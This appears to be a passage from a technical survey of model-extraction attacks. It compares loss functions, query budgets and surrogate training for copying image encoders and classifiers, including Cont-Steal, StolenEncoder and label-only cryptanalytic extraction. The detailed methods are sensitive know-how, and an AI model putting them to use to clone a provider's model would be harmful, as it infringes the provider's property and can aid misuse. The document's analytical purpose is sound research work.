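Agreement averaged 89.8% from embeddings, 89.4% from probabilities and 78.0% from the map coordinates across the six datasets and three target architectures, with one surrogate architecture throughout. Embeddings beat probabilities in 11 of the 18 cases and did worse in the other seven. Going from two numbers to a handful helped a lot, but going from a handful to as many as 256 barely helped. These targets were trained on the same classes used in the test, so their probabilities already summarized most of what mattered. An encoder trained without labels doesn't output such probabilities, so its embeddings may be more useful for copying.

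The information in an embedding helps an attacker only if the training loss can use it. Dziedzic and colleagues trained one copy on embeddings with the Wasserstein distance as the loss, and it reached 63.9% on CIFAR10, below the 66.9% they got from labels.

### Copying a classifier and copying an encoder

The two kinds of attack also train their copies to do different things. A surrogate that learns from CIFAR10 labels is trained only to separate ten classes, not to keep anything else about an image. It is therefore unsurprising that it reaches only 38.1% on house numbers, even with a new final layer, compared with 69.6% for the copy made from embeddings. Giving both copies a new layer allows a fair comparison of them as encoders, but only the attacker using embeddings was trying to make an encoder. On CIFAR10, the classifier's own task, the gap is 8.6 points, which is a fairer measure of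 how much embeddings help someone who only wants to sort pictures into those ten classes.

Embeddings contain no information about the final layer a company has trained on top of its encoder, perhaps on private labels. An attacker who wants to predict the company's decisions therefore has to see some of those decisions.

*A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that a surrogate trained on embeddings can classify nodes in graphs it has never seen, an ability that labels from a fixed set of classes cannot provide. The target, GraphCLIP, applies CLIP's idea to graphs, with a graph encoder in place of the image encoder. The attacker trains the surrogate by regression on the graph embeddings and uses the target's text encoder, which is normally a public model. The surrogate's accuracy on unseen graphs was only 0.15 percentage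 points below the target's on average over seven datasets, and the attack took 0.07% of the target's training time. Earlier attacks on graph networks had produced surrogates that worked on a single graph.

### Output type and the number of queries

The 2022 papers compared the accuracy of copies made from labels and from embeddings, but the original argument was about how many queries an attacker needs to reach a given accuracy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, reports a more direct measurement. Some services return a gradient with each prediction, showing how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. An attack called MEGEX used these gradients to copy a CIFAR10 classifier to 81.13% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while an earlier method that had only the predictions needed 20 million. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values,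 so adding the gradient made each reply roughly 300 times as long, up from ten numbers, and the number of queries fell by a factor of eight. This supports the claim that richer replies save queries, although the length of a reply is a poor predictor of how many.

Labels have also proved harder to work with than raw class scores in research on recovering a network's exact weights. Attackers in this field can still learn a surprising amount from labels, because they choose each query in light of earlier replies. Between two inputs with different labels there is a point where the label changes, and testing the midpoint halves the distance in which it can lie. Twenty queries locate the point to within a millionth of the original distance. By early 2024, cryptographers had an attack on raw scores whose running time grew only polynomially with the size of the network. Later that year, *Polynomial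 Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini et al., 2024) described one that needed only labels. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) then pointed out that some of the events this attack must observe become exponentially harder to find in deeper networks.

The same three researchers carried out a complete label-only attack on trained networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). Their copies agreed with the targets on more than 98% of random inputs. The targets had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each, and the attacker knew the architecture and could submit any input at high numerical precision. No attack of this kind is close to working on an image encoder, but the result shows that labels can contain enough information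 for a nearly complete copy.

For an ordinary attacker, the model they start from may matter more than whether the target returns embeddings or labels. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) copied CIFAR10 classifiers from labels alone, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures as queries. They started from ViT-L/16, a large public image network, and trained only a new final layer. The copy's agreement with the target was 94.28% when the target was also a final layer on ViT-L/16, and 73.20% when the target was built on the much smaller ResNet18.

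Part of that difference comes from the targets' own accuracy. The ViT-L/16 target was right on 97.61% of test images and its copy on 94.53%, so the two must agree on at least 92%. The ResNet18 target was right on only 80.74%. The result still shows that returning only labels may not protect a company's classifier if it is built on a public encoder, because an attacker can download the encoder and then has only one layer to copy. With more classes, that layer is larger and 5,000 labels produce a less faithful copy. Agreement with the ViT-L/16 targets was 60.52% for 67 kinds of indoor scene and 62.94% for 256 kinds of object.

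## Training a surrogate by regression on embeddings

The simplest way to copy an encoder is to train a surrogate to predict its embeddings by ordinary regression. Sha and colleagues call this the conventional attack, because attackers had long copied classifiers the same way, by training on the labels or class probabilities they output. Later papers use this attack as their baseline, so its results affect how good the newer methods look.

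### The procedure

The attacker sends each of $N$ images to the service once and saves the embeddings. They then choose an architecture for the surrogate, give it random starting weights and train it on small batches of the same images. For each image, the attacker measures how far the surrogate's embedding is from the saved one, and gradient descent changes the surrogate's weights to reduce the average distance:

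$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(f_t(x_i), f_s(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f_t$ is the target, $f_s$ is the surrogate and $d$ is a distance between two vectors. The attacker has each $f_t(x_i)$ saved on disk during training, so they can go through the images any number of times without paying for more queries. Liu and colleagues make 100 passes over 2,500 images to attack their CIFAR10 encoder, which gives 250,000 comparisons between surrogate and target embeddings from 2,500 queries. The saved embeddings take up about 5 megabytes. *Refine, Discriminate and Align* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more elaborate attack called RDA and reports that 100 passes of the conventional attack over 2,500 images took less than four minutes of training.

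The main danger is overfitting. The 2,500 embeddings contain 1.28 million numbers, while the ResNet34 surrogate has about 21 million weights, so it can fit the saved embeddings closely without learning how the target embeds other images. When Liu and colleagues trained on the original images alone, the surrogate's accuracy on traffic signs (GTSRB) was 44.47% with 1,500 images and 51.50% with 2,500, compared with 80.67% for the target. They therefore added a second term to the loss that trains the surrogate to map altered versions of each image to the embedding saved for the original.

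### When the embeddings differ in length

The distance $d$ requires both vectors to have the same number of values. When Wu and colleagues copied encoders downloaded from public collections, they assumed the attacker knew only the length of the target's embeddings. ResNet18 and ResNet34 both normally produce 512 values, so a ResNet34 surrogate needs no adjustment for a ResNet18 target. But Liu and colleagues also attacked an ImageNet encoder that returns 2,048 values and a CLIP encoder that returns 1,024.

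If the surrogate outputs fewer values than the target, an attacker can add a linear layer to the end of the surrogate. For example, if the surrogate's natural output $h(x)$ has 512 values and the target's embeddings have 2,048, the new output is $f_s(x) = Ah(x) + c$, where $A$ is a $2{,}048 \times 512$ matrix. The attacker trains the layer's roughly one million weights along with the rest of the surrogate. The layer's outputs can vary in at most 512 independent directions, so if the target's embeddings vary in more, some error will remain however long the training lasts. Replacing the linear layer with a small nonlinear network removes this limit.

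After training, an attacker who wants to add vectors to an existing search index has to keep the extra layer, but one who only wants to classify images can discard it, because any linear probe on $Ah(x)+c$ is also a linear probe on $h(x)$. Instead of adding a layer, the attacker could compress the purchased embeddings to 512 values, for example with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most. This makes the regression easier, but the surrogate's outputs are not interchangeable with the service's.

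### Four ways to measure the error

Write $t$ for the target's embedding of an image and $s$ for the surrogate's. Papers in this field use four measures of the difference:

- Squared error is $\sum_j (s_j - t_j)^2$. Mean squared error (MSE) divides this by the number of values.
- The $\ell_2$ or Euclidean distance is the square root of the squared error.
- The $\ell_1$ distance is $\sum_j |s_j - t_j|$.
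- Cosine distance is $1 - \cos(s,t)$, where $\cos(s,t) = s\cdot t / (\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert)$. It depends only on the vectors' directions.

Suppose the target's embedding is $(3,4)$, and two surrogates return $(6,8)$ and $(3,3)$.

| Copy | Squared error | MSE | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(6,8)$ | 25 | 12.5 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| $(3,3)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

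By cosine distance, $(6,8)$ is a perfect copy, since it points in exactly the same direction as $(3,4)$ and is merely twice as long. By the other measures, $(3,3)$ is much better. The following identity shows how the measures are related:

$$\lVert s-t\rVert^2 = (\lVert s\rVert - \lVert t\rVert)^2 + 2\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert\,(1-\cos(s,t))$$

The first term is the error in length and the second is the error in direction. For $(6,8)$ they are 25 and 0, and for $(3,3)$ they are about 0.57 and 0.43. Squared error multiplies the directional error by the lengths of the vectors, so it gives more weight to images with long embeddings, while cosine distance weights all images equally.

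Squared error and $\ell_2$ distance rank any two copies of a single embedding in the same order, but they weight images differently during training. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the surrogate's embedding $s$ is $2(s-t)$, where $t$ is the target's embedding, so an image with ten times the distance between $s$ and $t$ has ten times the influence. The gradient of the $\ell_2$ distance has length 1 at any nonzero distance, so images that the surrogate already fits well keep as much influence as the rest.

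### The disagreement over cosine distance

Liu and colleagues compared three of these distances on GTSRB, and $\ell_2$ gave the most accurate copy each time. For a target pre-trained on STL10, the copy's accuracy was 74.57% with $\ell_2$, 72.82% with $\ell_1$ and 59.11% with cosine distance. For their other two targets, accuracy was 17 and 18 points higher with $\ell_2$ than with cosine distance. They conclude that cosine distance is a poor choice because it ignores vector length, and they criticize a concurrent attack by Cong, He and Zhang for using it.

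Wu and colleagues found the opposite. Their copies averaged 72.54% accuracy over seven classification tasks with cosine similarity and 61.00% with MSE. Cosine similarity gave higher accuracy on every task, by margins from 2.4 points on MNIST to 22.7 on GTSRB.

Both groups tested on GTSRB, so the choice of task does not explain the reversal. Both also attacked a ResNet18 they had trained with SimCLR on CIFAR10, which makes the comparison fairly close.

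| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | ResNet34 | ResNet18 |
| Images | 2,500 from ImageNet | 2,500 from Tiny ImageNet |
| Embedding to reproduce | that of the original image | average over 10 altered views |
| Surrogate's input | original and one altered view | five altered views |
| Euclidean loss | $\ell_2$ distance | MSE |
| Classifier | two hidden layers, 500 passes | linear probe, 100 passes |
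| Target's GTSRB accuracy | 80.67% | 61.76% |
| Copy, Euclidean loss | 79.43% | 32.79% |
| Copy, cosine loss | 61.07% | 55.53% |

The two cosine copies are less than 6 points apart, while the Euclidean copies are 47 apart. The main question is why Euclidean regression worked so well for Liu and colleagues and so badly for Wu and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues also ran Liu and colleagues' whole method, StolenEncoder, as a baseline. Its copy had 63.70% of the target's GTSRB accuracy, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 98%. Wu and colleagues wrote their own implementation because the original code was not public, according to the code repository *Refine, Discriminate and Align (RDA)*, by ShuchiWu. Something in their setup or code therefore seems to hold back Euclidean losses in general. The averaged embeddings can't be the only cause, because this baseline doesn't use them.

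One possible cause of the gap is how the classifier is trained. If the surrogate's embedding points $\varphi$ degrees away from the target's, the Euclidean error is smallest when the surrogate's vector has length $\lVert t\rVert\cos\varphi$, which is half the target's length at 60 degrees. Euclidean losses therefore favor short embeddings on images where the surrogate has the direction wrong. A classifier that takes small, fixed training steps learns slowly from short vectors, and Wu and colleagues stopped after 100 passes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, even the target's accuracy rose from 65.47% after 100 passes to 80.67% after 500. Rescaling every encoder's embeddings to the same average length before training the classifiers would show how much of the gap comes from embedding length.

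The difference between MSE and $\ell_2$ may also contribute, since a few badly fitted images can dominate training with MSE. The smaller surrogate and the different images may contribute too. The two papers differ in all of these ways, so their results can't separate the causes.

Liu and colleagues' explanation for the poor cosine results is not very convincing either. Length is only one property of a vector with 512 values. If a surrogate got every embedding's direction right but its length wrong, a linear probe without the constant $b$ would still rank the classes in the same order, because multiplying an embedding by a positive number multiplies all the class scores by the same number. Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that length matters little, because adding a squared-error term to the cosine loss, with both terms on a logarithmic scale, changed the seven-task average only from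 72.54% to 72.55%.

Dziedzic and colleagues provide a third, less direct comparison. They used either MSE or SimSiam's loss, which is based on cosine similarity, to copy an encoder trained on SVHN. Linear-probe accuracy on SVHN was 80.6% with MSE and 66.7% with SimSiam's loss, and MSE was also about 2 points ahead on CIFAR10 and STL10. Linear probes therefore do not always favor cosine, but the SimSiam version also used altered images and an additional prediction head, which could account for the difference.

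None of this establishes that one distance is better in general. An attacker can train one surrogate with each distance on the same saved embeddings and keep the better one, without making more queries. If they need the vectors themselves to match, the choice depends on how they will use them. Vector length matters in a search index that ranks by Euclidean distance, but not in one that ranks by cosine similarity.

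The $\ell_1$ results are less contentious, at 1.6 to 4.9 points below $\ell_2$. Liu and colleagues suspect that $\ell_1$ produces exact matches on some values and large errors on others. A related reason is that when the surrogate can't determine a value, the best prediction under $\ell_1$ is the median of the plausible values. If a value is 0 in 60% of similar-looking images and 1 in the rest, predicting 0 minimizes $\ell_1$ but loses the feature entirely, while predicting 0.4 minimizes squared error.

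### Losses borrowed from classifier distillation

Results for distillation losses differ even more. Liu and colleagues' distilled copy of a CIFAR10 encoder reached only 9.54% accuracy on GTSRB, where random guessing among 43 classes gives about 2%. Sha and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR10, where guessing gives 10%. Their copy trained with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence reached 20.3% with CIFAR10 images as queries and 16.2% with STL10 images, compared with 79.0% and 50.0% for squared error. Yet Wu and colleagues' KL copy reached 77.35% on CIFAR10 and averaged 70.58% over the seven tasks, well above their MSE copy. On GTSRB it reached 57.04%, slightly better than their cosine copy.

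Liu and colleagues applied the loss by passing both encoders' embeddings through a softmax with a temperature of 1 and minimizing the cross-entropy between the results. This gives the same gradients as minimizing KL divergence, because the two losses differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the surrogate. Neither Sha and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues say how they turned embeddings into probabilities, and this detail could matter a lot.

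Let $p$ be the softmax of the target's embedding $t$, let $q$ be the softmax of the surrogate's embedding $s$, and let $\delta_j = s_j - t_j$. When the errors are small,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j\,(\delta_j - \bar\delta)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_j p_j\delta_j$$

This is a squared error that weights each value by the probability the softmax gives it. Because of the $\bar\delta$ term, adding the same constant to every value in an embedding does not change the loss. The surrogate can therefore be wrong along one of 512 directions without penalty, which is far too little to explain accuracy close to guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to cross-entropy being designed for classifiers, but that does not explain why KL worked for Wu and colleagues.

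The weights $p_j$ are more likely to cause trouble. If one value in an embedding is 10 and the other 511 are 0, the softmax gives the large value about 98% of the probability. Training then does little to correct the other 511 values, although a downstream classifier may depend on them. This could have happened in Sha and colleagues' experiments if their targets produced large values.

If all the values are small, the weights are nearly equal, at about $1/512$ each, and KL divergence is close to half the MSE. It is then a reasonable loss, but its gradients are tiny. Liu and colleagues' target seems to produce such small values, because rounding its embeddings to one decimal place lowered its GTSRB accuracy from 80.67% to 72.87%, so differences of less than 0.1 must carry useful information. Their published algorithm takes plain gradient steps. If their experiments did the same, the distilled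 surrogate may have barely moved from its random starting weights in 100 passes. Wu and colleagues used Adam, which largely cancels the effect of the gradients' overall size.

They may also have scaled the embeddings to length 1 before the softmax. For such vectors, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to cosine distance, except that it ignores any constant added to every coordinate. That would explain why their KL average (70.58%) is much closer to their cosine average (72.54%) than to their MSE average (61.00%). So a distillation loss can probably work on embeddings if the attacker chooses the scale and temperature well, but it then works much like the simpler distances.

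### Wasserstein and Barlow Twins losses

Dziedzic and colleagues also tried two less obvious losses on a CIFAR10 encoder, with 9,000 queries. Both did worse than MSE.

| Loss | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 75.5% | 64.8% | 58.8% |
| Wasserstein | 63.9% | 50.8% | 49.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 26.9% | 26.6% | 26.2% |

The order was the same when they copied an SVHN encoder, with accuracy on SVHN of 80.6% for MSE, 69.4% for Wasserstein and 19.4% for Barlow Twins.

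The Wasserstein distance measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of sand. It is useful for comparing collections of values whose order doesn't matter, but order matters in an embedding because a classifier gives each position its own weight. If the loss treated embeddings as unordered collections, $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ would count as identical, and the surrogate could put the right values in the wrong places. That would explain the results, although Dziedzic and colleagues do not say how they applied the distance.

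Barlow Twins is a method of self-supervised pre-training. Its loss uses a matrix $C$, where $C_{jk}$ is the correlation, over a batch of images, between value $j$ of one embedding and value $k$ of the other:

$$L = \sum_j (1 - C_{jj})^2 + \beta\sum_j\sum_{k\neq j} C_{jk}^2$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is low when matching positions rise and fall together, which is what a copy needs. The second is low when different positions are uncorrelated. In pre-training, the second term stops the network from storing the same information twice, but it conflicts with copying. If the surrogate were identical to the target, $C$ would contain the correlations among the target's own values, which SimCLR does not force to be zero. A perfect copy would therefore incur a penalty, which the surrogate could reduce by moving away from the target. With regression on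 embeddings, a perfect copy has zero loss.

### Fitting each image alone

Sha and colleagues mainly criticize regression for fitting each image's embedding separately. The loss never compares the embeddings of different images, although a downstream classifier depends on their relative positions.

Suppose the target encoder maps a truck image to $(3,4)$ and a frog image to $(3,5)$. One surrogate maps them to $(3,4.5)$ and $(3,5.5)$, and another maps both to $(3,4.5)$. Both surrogates are off by 0.5 on each image, so they have the same squared error and the same $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ distances from the target. A retrained classifier can separate the first surrogate's embeddings as easily as the target's, because both are shifted by the same amount, but it can't separate the second surrogate's embeddings, because they are identical.

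Regression does constrain these relations indirectly, since a surrogate that reproduced every embedding exactly would also reproduce every relation. If the surrogate's embeddings of two images are off by at most $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the distance between the two embeddings differs from the target's by at most $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$.

The bound $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ is useful only when it is smaller than the distance between the two images' embeddings. In the example, the two errors of 0.5 add up to 1, which equals the distance between the truck and frog embeddings, so the surrogate can map both images to the same point.

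Collecting more embeddings brings diminishing returns when the images are unlike the target's training data. When Dziedzic and colleagues queried a CIFAR10 encoder with images of house numbers and trained a surrogate with MSE, its accuracy on CIFAR10 rose from 36.1% with 500 queries to 55.6% with 5,000. Using 50,000 queries raised it only to 61.6%, still 17 points below the target. They conclude that MSE tends to be the better choice when the attacker can make few queries.

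## Training a surrogate with a contrastive loss

A surrogate that shifts every embedding slightly can have the same regression loss as one that maps a truck and a frog to the same point. A contrastive loss directly penalizes giving the two images the same embedding, because it compares each of the surrogate's embeddings with the embeddings of other images as well as with the one it should match. Sha and colleagues based their Cont-Steal attack on this idea.

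### The Cont-Steal loss

The attacker goes through the surrogate dataset in batches of $N$ images. For each image $x_i$, they make two augmented views with RandAugment, which here applies two randomly chosen alterations at a fixed strength. They send one view to the target, which returns an embedding $t_i$, and pass the other through the surrogate to get $s_i$. They make new views in every pass over the data, so every pass requires new queries.

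Let $c(u,v)$ be the cosine similarity of two vectors and $\tau$ the temperature. The loss for image $i$ has three parts:

$$P_i = e^{c(s_i,t_i)/\tau}, \qquad T_i = \sum_{k\neq i} e^{c(s_i,t_k)/\tau}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{k\neq i} e^{c(s_i,s_k)/\tau}$$

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{P_i}{P_i + T_i + S_i}$$

$P_i$ comes from the positive pair, the two encoders' embeddings of the same image. $T_i$ compares the surrogate's embedding of that image with the target's embeddings of the other images in the batch, and $S_i$ compares it with the surrogate's own embeddings of those other images. Training updates only the surrogate's weights to minimize the average of $\ell_i$ over the batch. This raises the similarity in $P_i$ and lowers the similarities in $T_i$ and $S_i$.

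Take a batch of two images and a temperature of 0.5. Suppose the surrogate's embedding of one image has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the target's embedding of that image, 0.3 with the target's embedding of the other image, and 0.1 with the surrogate's own embedding of the other image. Then

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{1.6}}{e^{1.6}+e^{0.6}+e^{0.2}} = -\log\frac{4.95}{4.95+1.82+1.22} \approx 0.48$$

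The three terms make up 62%, 23% and 15% of the denominator. These shares also determine the gradient. Training lowers the two mismatched similarities in proportion to 23 and 15, and raises the matched one in proportion to their sum, 38. As the match improves, the matched term's share approaches 100% and all three adjustments shrink toward zero.

The positive pair appears in the denominator because the published sum over the target's embeddings includes image $i$ itself. Wu and colleagues adapted the loss for their own attack and left the positive pair out of the denominator. In their version, the same three similarities would give a loss of −0.49, and the pull toward the matching embedding would not weaken as the match improved.

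### Fixed anchors

The formula is almost identical to SimCLR's, with the same $2N-1$ terms in the denominator for a batch of $N$ images, but the $t_k$ are fixed. In SimCLR, multiplying every embedding by the same orthogonal matrix leaves all the cosines unchanged, so the loss does not depend on the orientation of the space. In Cont-Steal, rotating the surrogate's embeddings leaves $S_i$ unchanged but changes $P_i$ and $T_i, because the target's embeddings do not rotate with them. If the target's embeddings of the surrogate dataset vary in every direction, no rotation preserves all the similarities between surrogate and target embeddings. A Cont-Steal copy should therefore end up with roughly the same orientation as its target, unlike an independently trained encoder.

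The lengths of the surrogate's vectors remain free, as they do with any loss based only on cosine similarity.

Fixed anchors also change the role of negatives. SimCLR needs them because otherwise the encoder could match all its positive pairs perfectly by giving every image the same embedding. A surrogate can't match the target this way, because the target's embeddings differ from image to image. Regression works without negatives for the same reason. Negatives are therefore optional in copying, and only experiments can show whether they improve the result.

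They also have a drawback, because an exact copy does not generally minimize the loss. Suppose the batch contains two images whose target embeddings have length 1 and lie 60 degrees apart. The table compares three surrogates at a temperature of 0.5, ignoring the effect of augmentation.

| Surrogate | Angle between its two embeddings | Squared error per image | Cont-Steal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both images at the midpoint | 0° | 0.27 | 1.20 |
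| Exact copy | 60° | 0 | 0.55 |
| Each embedding turned 54° outward | 168° | 0.82 | 0.17 |

The loss penalizes merging the images, as intended, but it also rewards pushing them much farther apart than the target does. A low temperature nearly removes this reward. At 0.07, the value Wu and colleagues used, the exact copy's loss is only 0.002, so moving away from it can barely lower the loss, while merging the images still raises it to 2.17. In larger batches, the pushes from different images partly cancel, so the distortion should be smaller than here.

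When Wu and colleagues copied CLIP, they gave the contrastive part of their loss one twentieth of the weight of the part that aligns matching embeddings. They did this because CLIP's image embeddings are less evenly spread than those of an encoder trained on images alone, and a large contrastive weight would have spread the surrogate's embeddings too evenly.

### Cont-Steal compared with other attacks

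Sha and colleagues tested Cont-Steal mainly on ResNet18 encoders that they had trained themselves. In one experiment, the target was a MoCo encoder trained on CIFAR10, and the attacker had only STL10 images. They fitted a linear CIFAR10 classifier to the target encoder and to each copy, then measured how often the copy's classifier agreed with the target's. Agreement was 84.1% for Cont-Steal and 47.9% for regression with squared error. The first version of their paper reported 85.2% and 59.0% for the same kind of test, so the regression result changed much more between versions than the Cont-Steal result.

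Cont-Steal's advantage over regression was smaller when the attacker had the target's own training images. In the first version, with a SimCLR target, its agreement was 5.5 points higher than regression's with CIFAR10 queries and 20.7 points higher with STL10 queries.

These comparisons change several things at once. The regression attack uses unaltered images, squared error and one saved embedding per image, while Cont-Steal uses altered images, cosine similarity, negatives and new embeddings in every pass. A later comparison of five methods helps separate these factors. Both the target and the downstream task used CIFAR10.

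| Method | Agreement, CIFAR10 queries | Accuracy, CIFAR10 queries | Agreement, STL10 queries | Accuracy, STL10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 21.3% | 20.3% | 17.8% | 16.2% |
| Regression | 78.5% | 79.0% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| StolenEncoder | 81.1% | 80.8% | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| InfoNCE | 82.6% | 82.8% | 80.6% | 79.7% |
| Cont-Steal | 84.5% | 85.4% | 82.9% | 82.8% |

StolenEncoder, the attack by Liu and colleagues, uses augmented images but no negatives. With STL10 queries, its agreement is 26.7 points higher than plain regression's, while Cont-Steal's is 33 points higher. Most of Cont-Steal's advantage in that setting therefore seems to come from augmentation, or at least does not require negatives. With CIFAR10 queries, StolenEncoder gains 2.6 points over plain regression and Cont-Steal gains 6.

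InfoNCE and Cont-Steal differ by only about 2 points of agreement. Both use the target's embeddings of other images as negatives, and Cont-Steal adds the surrogate's own embeddings. Sha and colleagues took the InfoNCE baseline from the attacks of Dziedzic and colleagues, and they list augmentation as another difference between those attacks and Cont-Steal. If their version of InfoNCE used unaltered images, the extra negatives may contribute less than 2 points.

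### Which negatives were removed

A separate experiment by Sha and colleagues seems to show a far larger effect. They trained some surrogates with the full loss and others with one group of negatives removed, using a BYOL target and four sets of query images.

| Query images | Agreement without the removed negatives | Agreement with the full loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 24.2% | 84.4% |
| STL10 | 31.4% | 81.7% |
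| Fashion-MNIST | 21.5% | 64.7% |
| SVHN | 17.6% | 65.5% |

The paper is inconsistent about which term they removed. The row labels give it as the term for negatives from the target, $T_i$ in the notation above, while the text gives it as the term for negatives from the surrogate, $S_i$. They almost certainly intended to test removing $S_i$, because the discussion appears under a heading about surrogate-generated negatives and explains the result by saying that these negatives act as extra "anchors". The first version of the paper has the same mismatch. The table's caption and the text also differ on whether the target was trained on STL10 or CIFAR10.

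Even with that settled, the size of the effect is hard to believe. Removing $S_i$ leaves

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{P_i}{P_i+T_i}$$

which is InfoNCE. In the comparison of five methods, InfoNCE had 80.6% agreement with STL10 queries, but here what should be the same loss has 31.4%. The targets and downstream tasks may differ, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points.

The number of negatives can't explain it either. Adding $S_i$ roughly doubles the negatives for each embedding, as doubling the batch size does. When Sha and colleagues varied the batch size for a CIFAR10 target and STL10 queries, agreement was highest (82.7%) with 16 images per batch, which gives each embedding 30 negatives, and lowest (77.5%) with 256, which gives it 510. Smaller batches also mean more weight updates per pass, which may hide some benefit from extra negatives, but a 50-point benefit would be visible.

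The first version of the paper reported much smaller effects. With STL10 queries, adding the negatives raised agreement from 51.4% to 68.7% and accuracy from 48.3% to 62.5%. With CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 queries, agreement rose by about 6 points while accuracy fell slightly. Wu and colleagues also found a modest effect in their own setup, where a loss with both groups of negatives averaged 72.2% accuracy over seven tasks, compared with 69.4% for InfoNCE. The surrogate's own negatives more plausibly add two or three points than fifty. The low figures in the ablation may come from a training failure or from a change to the loss that differs from the one described in the text.

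### InfoNCE and SoftNN

Dziedzic and colleagues tested contrastive losses in a simpler form. Their "direct extraction" attack compares the two encoders' outputs without a projection head, and the InfoNCE and SoftNN attacks in their main comparison used no augmentation. The attacker can therefore save each embedding once and use it both as the match for its own image and as a negative for other images, so negatives require no extra queries.

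SoftNN, the soft nearest neighbor loss, has a similar structure to InfoNCE but in its usual form measures closeness by squared Euclidean distance:

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{-\lVert s_i-t_i\rVert^2/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{-\lVert s_i-t_k\rVert^2/\tau}}$$

Here the sum includes $k=i$, and some versions of the loss also include the surrogate's other embeddings. The lengths of the surrogate's vectors now matter, which would explain why the SoftNN copy was closest to the target after 9,000 queries and the InfoNCE copy was farthest.

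With the CIFAR10 target, SoftNN beat both MSE and InfoNCE by 1 to 3 points on CIFAR10 and STL10. The ranking changed when Dziedzic and colleagues attacked an encoder trained on SVHN, again using 9,000 queries but drawing them from the SVHN test set.

| Encoder | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 57.5% | 50.6% | 80.5% |
| Copy, MSE | 51.2% | 46.3% | 80.6% |
| Copy, SoftNN | 48.4% | 44.6% | 78.6% |
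| Copy, InfoNCE | 56.3% | 50.4% | 86.2% |
| Copy, SupCon | 42.3% | 33.9% | 92.1% |

InfoNCE beat MSE by 4 to 6 points on every task, while SoftNN scored below MSE on all of them. InfoNCE and SoftNN both use negatives, so using negatives is not enough to beat MSE.

SupCon (supervised contrastive loss) also treats different images of the same class as positive pairs, so unlike the other losses, it needs labels for the query images. Its 92.1% on SVHN is far above the target's accuracy and must come largely from those labels. The queries also came from the test set, so if the evaluation used the standard test images, the surrogate had already been trained with labels for many of them. The same problem affects SupCon's 78.5% on CIFAR10, the highest accuracy of any copy of the CIFAR10 encoder in that comparison.

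### Recreating the projection head

SimCLR computes its loss on the output of a projection head, so an attacker might expect to do better by reconstructing the head and comparing the encoders on its output. Dziedzic and colleagues tried this in two stages. The attacker first sends two augmented views of each image to the target and trains a new head to give matching outputs for the two views. The attacker then passes the target's embeddings through this head before computing the loss that trains the surrogate.

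They compared this method with direct extraction and with an attack that had access to the target's real head. All three used 9,000 CIFAR10 queries against a CIFAR10 encoder.

| Attack | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct extraction, SoftNN | 76.9% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| Recreated head, SimSiam training | 59.9% | 52.8% | 56.3% |
| Real head, InfoNCE | 75.6% | 65.0% | 69.8% |

The attacks also use different losses, so the 17-point gap on CIFAR10 does not measure the effect of the head alone. Direct extraction with InfoNCE is a fairer comparison for the real head, and it reached 75.5%, 64.6% and 69.6%. Access to the real head added between 0.1 and 0.4 points, so even a perfect reconstruction of the head would probably have helped little in this setting.

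The reconstruction is also unlikely to be perfect. Many different heads can map two views of an image to similar outputs, and the attacker's data does not show which one the provider used. These heads learn to discard whatever differs between views. Chen and colleagues found that SimCLR's head discards almost all information about an image's rotation, although the embedding keeps it. If the attacker compares encoders after the head, the surrogate is not trained to reproduce the discarded features, which a downstream classifier may need. Direct extraction compares the complete embeddings, so it trains the surrogate on those features too.

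Dziedzic and colleagues report that a recreated head improved downstream accuracy for losses such as InfoNCE and reduced it for losses such as MSE. They still preferred direct extraction, partly because it performed as well or better overall and partly because sending two views of the same image makes an attack easier to detect.

### When negatives help

Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that MSE tends to work better with few queries and InfoNCE with many. Their clearest evidence comes from copying a CIFAR10 encoder using SVHN images as queries. The table gives the copies' accuracy on CIFAR10, where the target scored 79.0%.

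| Queries | MSE | InfoNCE | SoftNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 36.1% | 35.7% | 39.3% |
| 1,000 | 43.4% | 38.6% | 40.0% |
| 5,000 | 55.6% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| 10,000 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| 20,000 | 58.1% | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| 30,000 | 60.6% | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| 50,000 | 61.6% | 71.8% | 70.9% |

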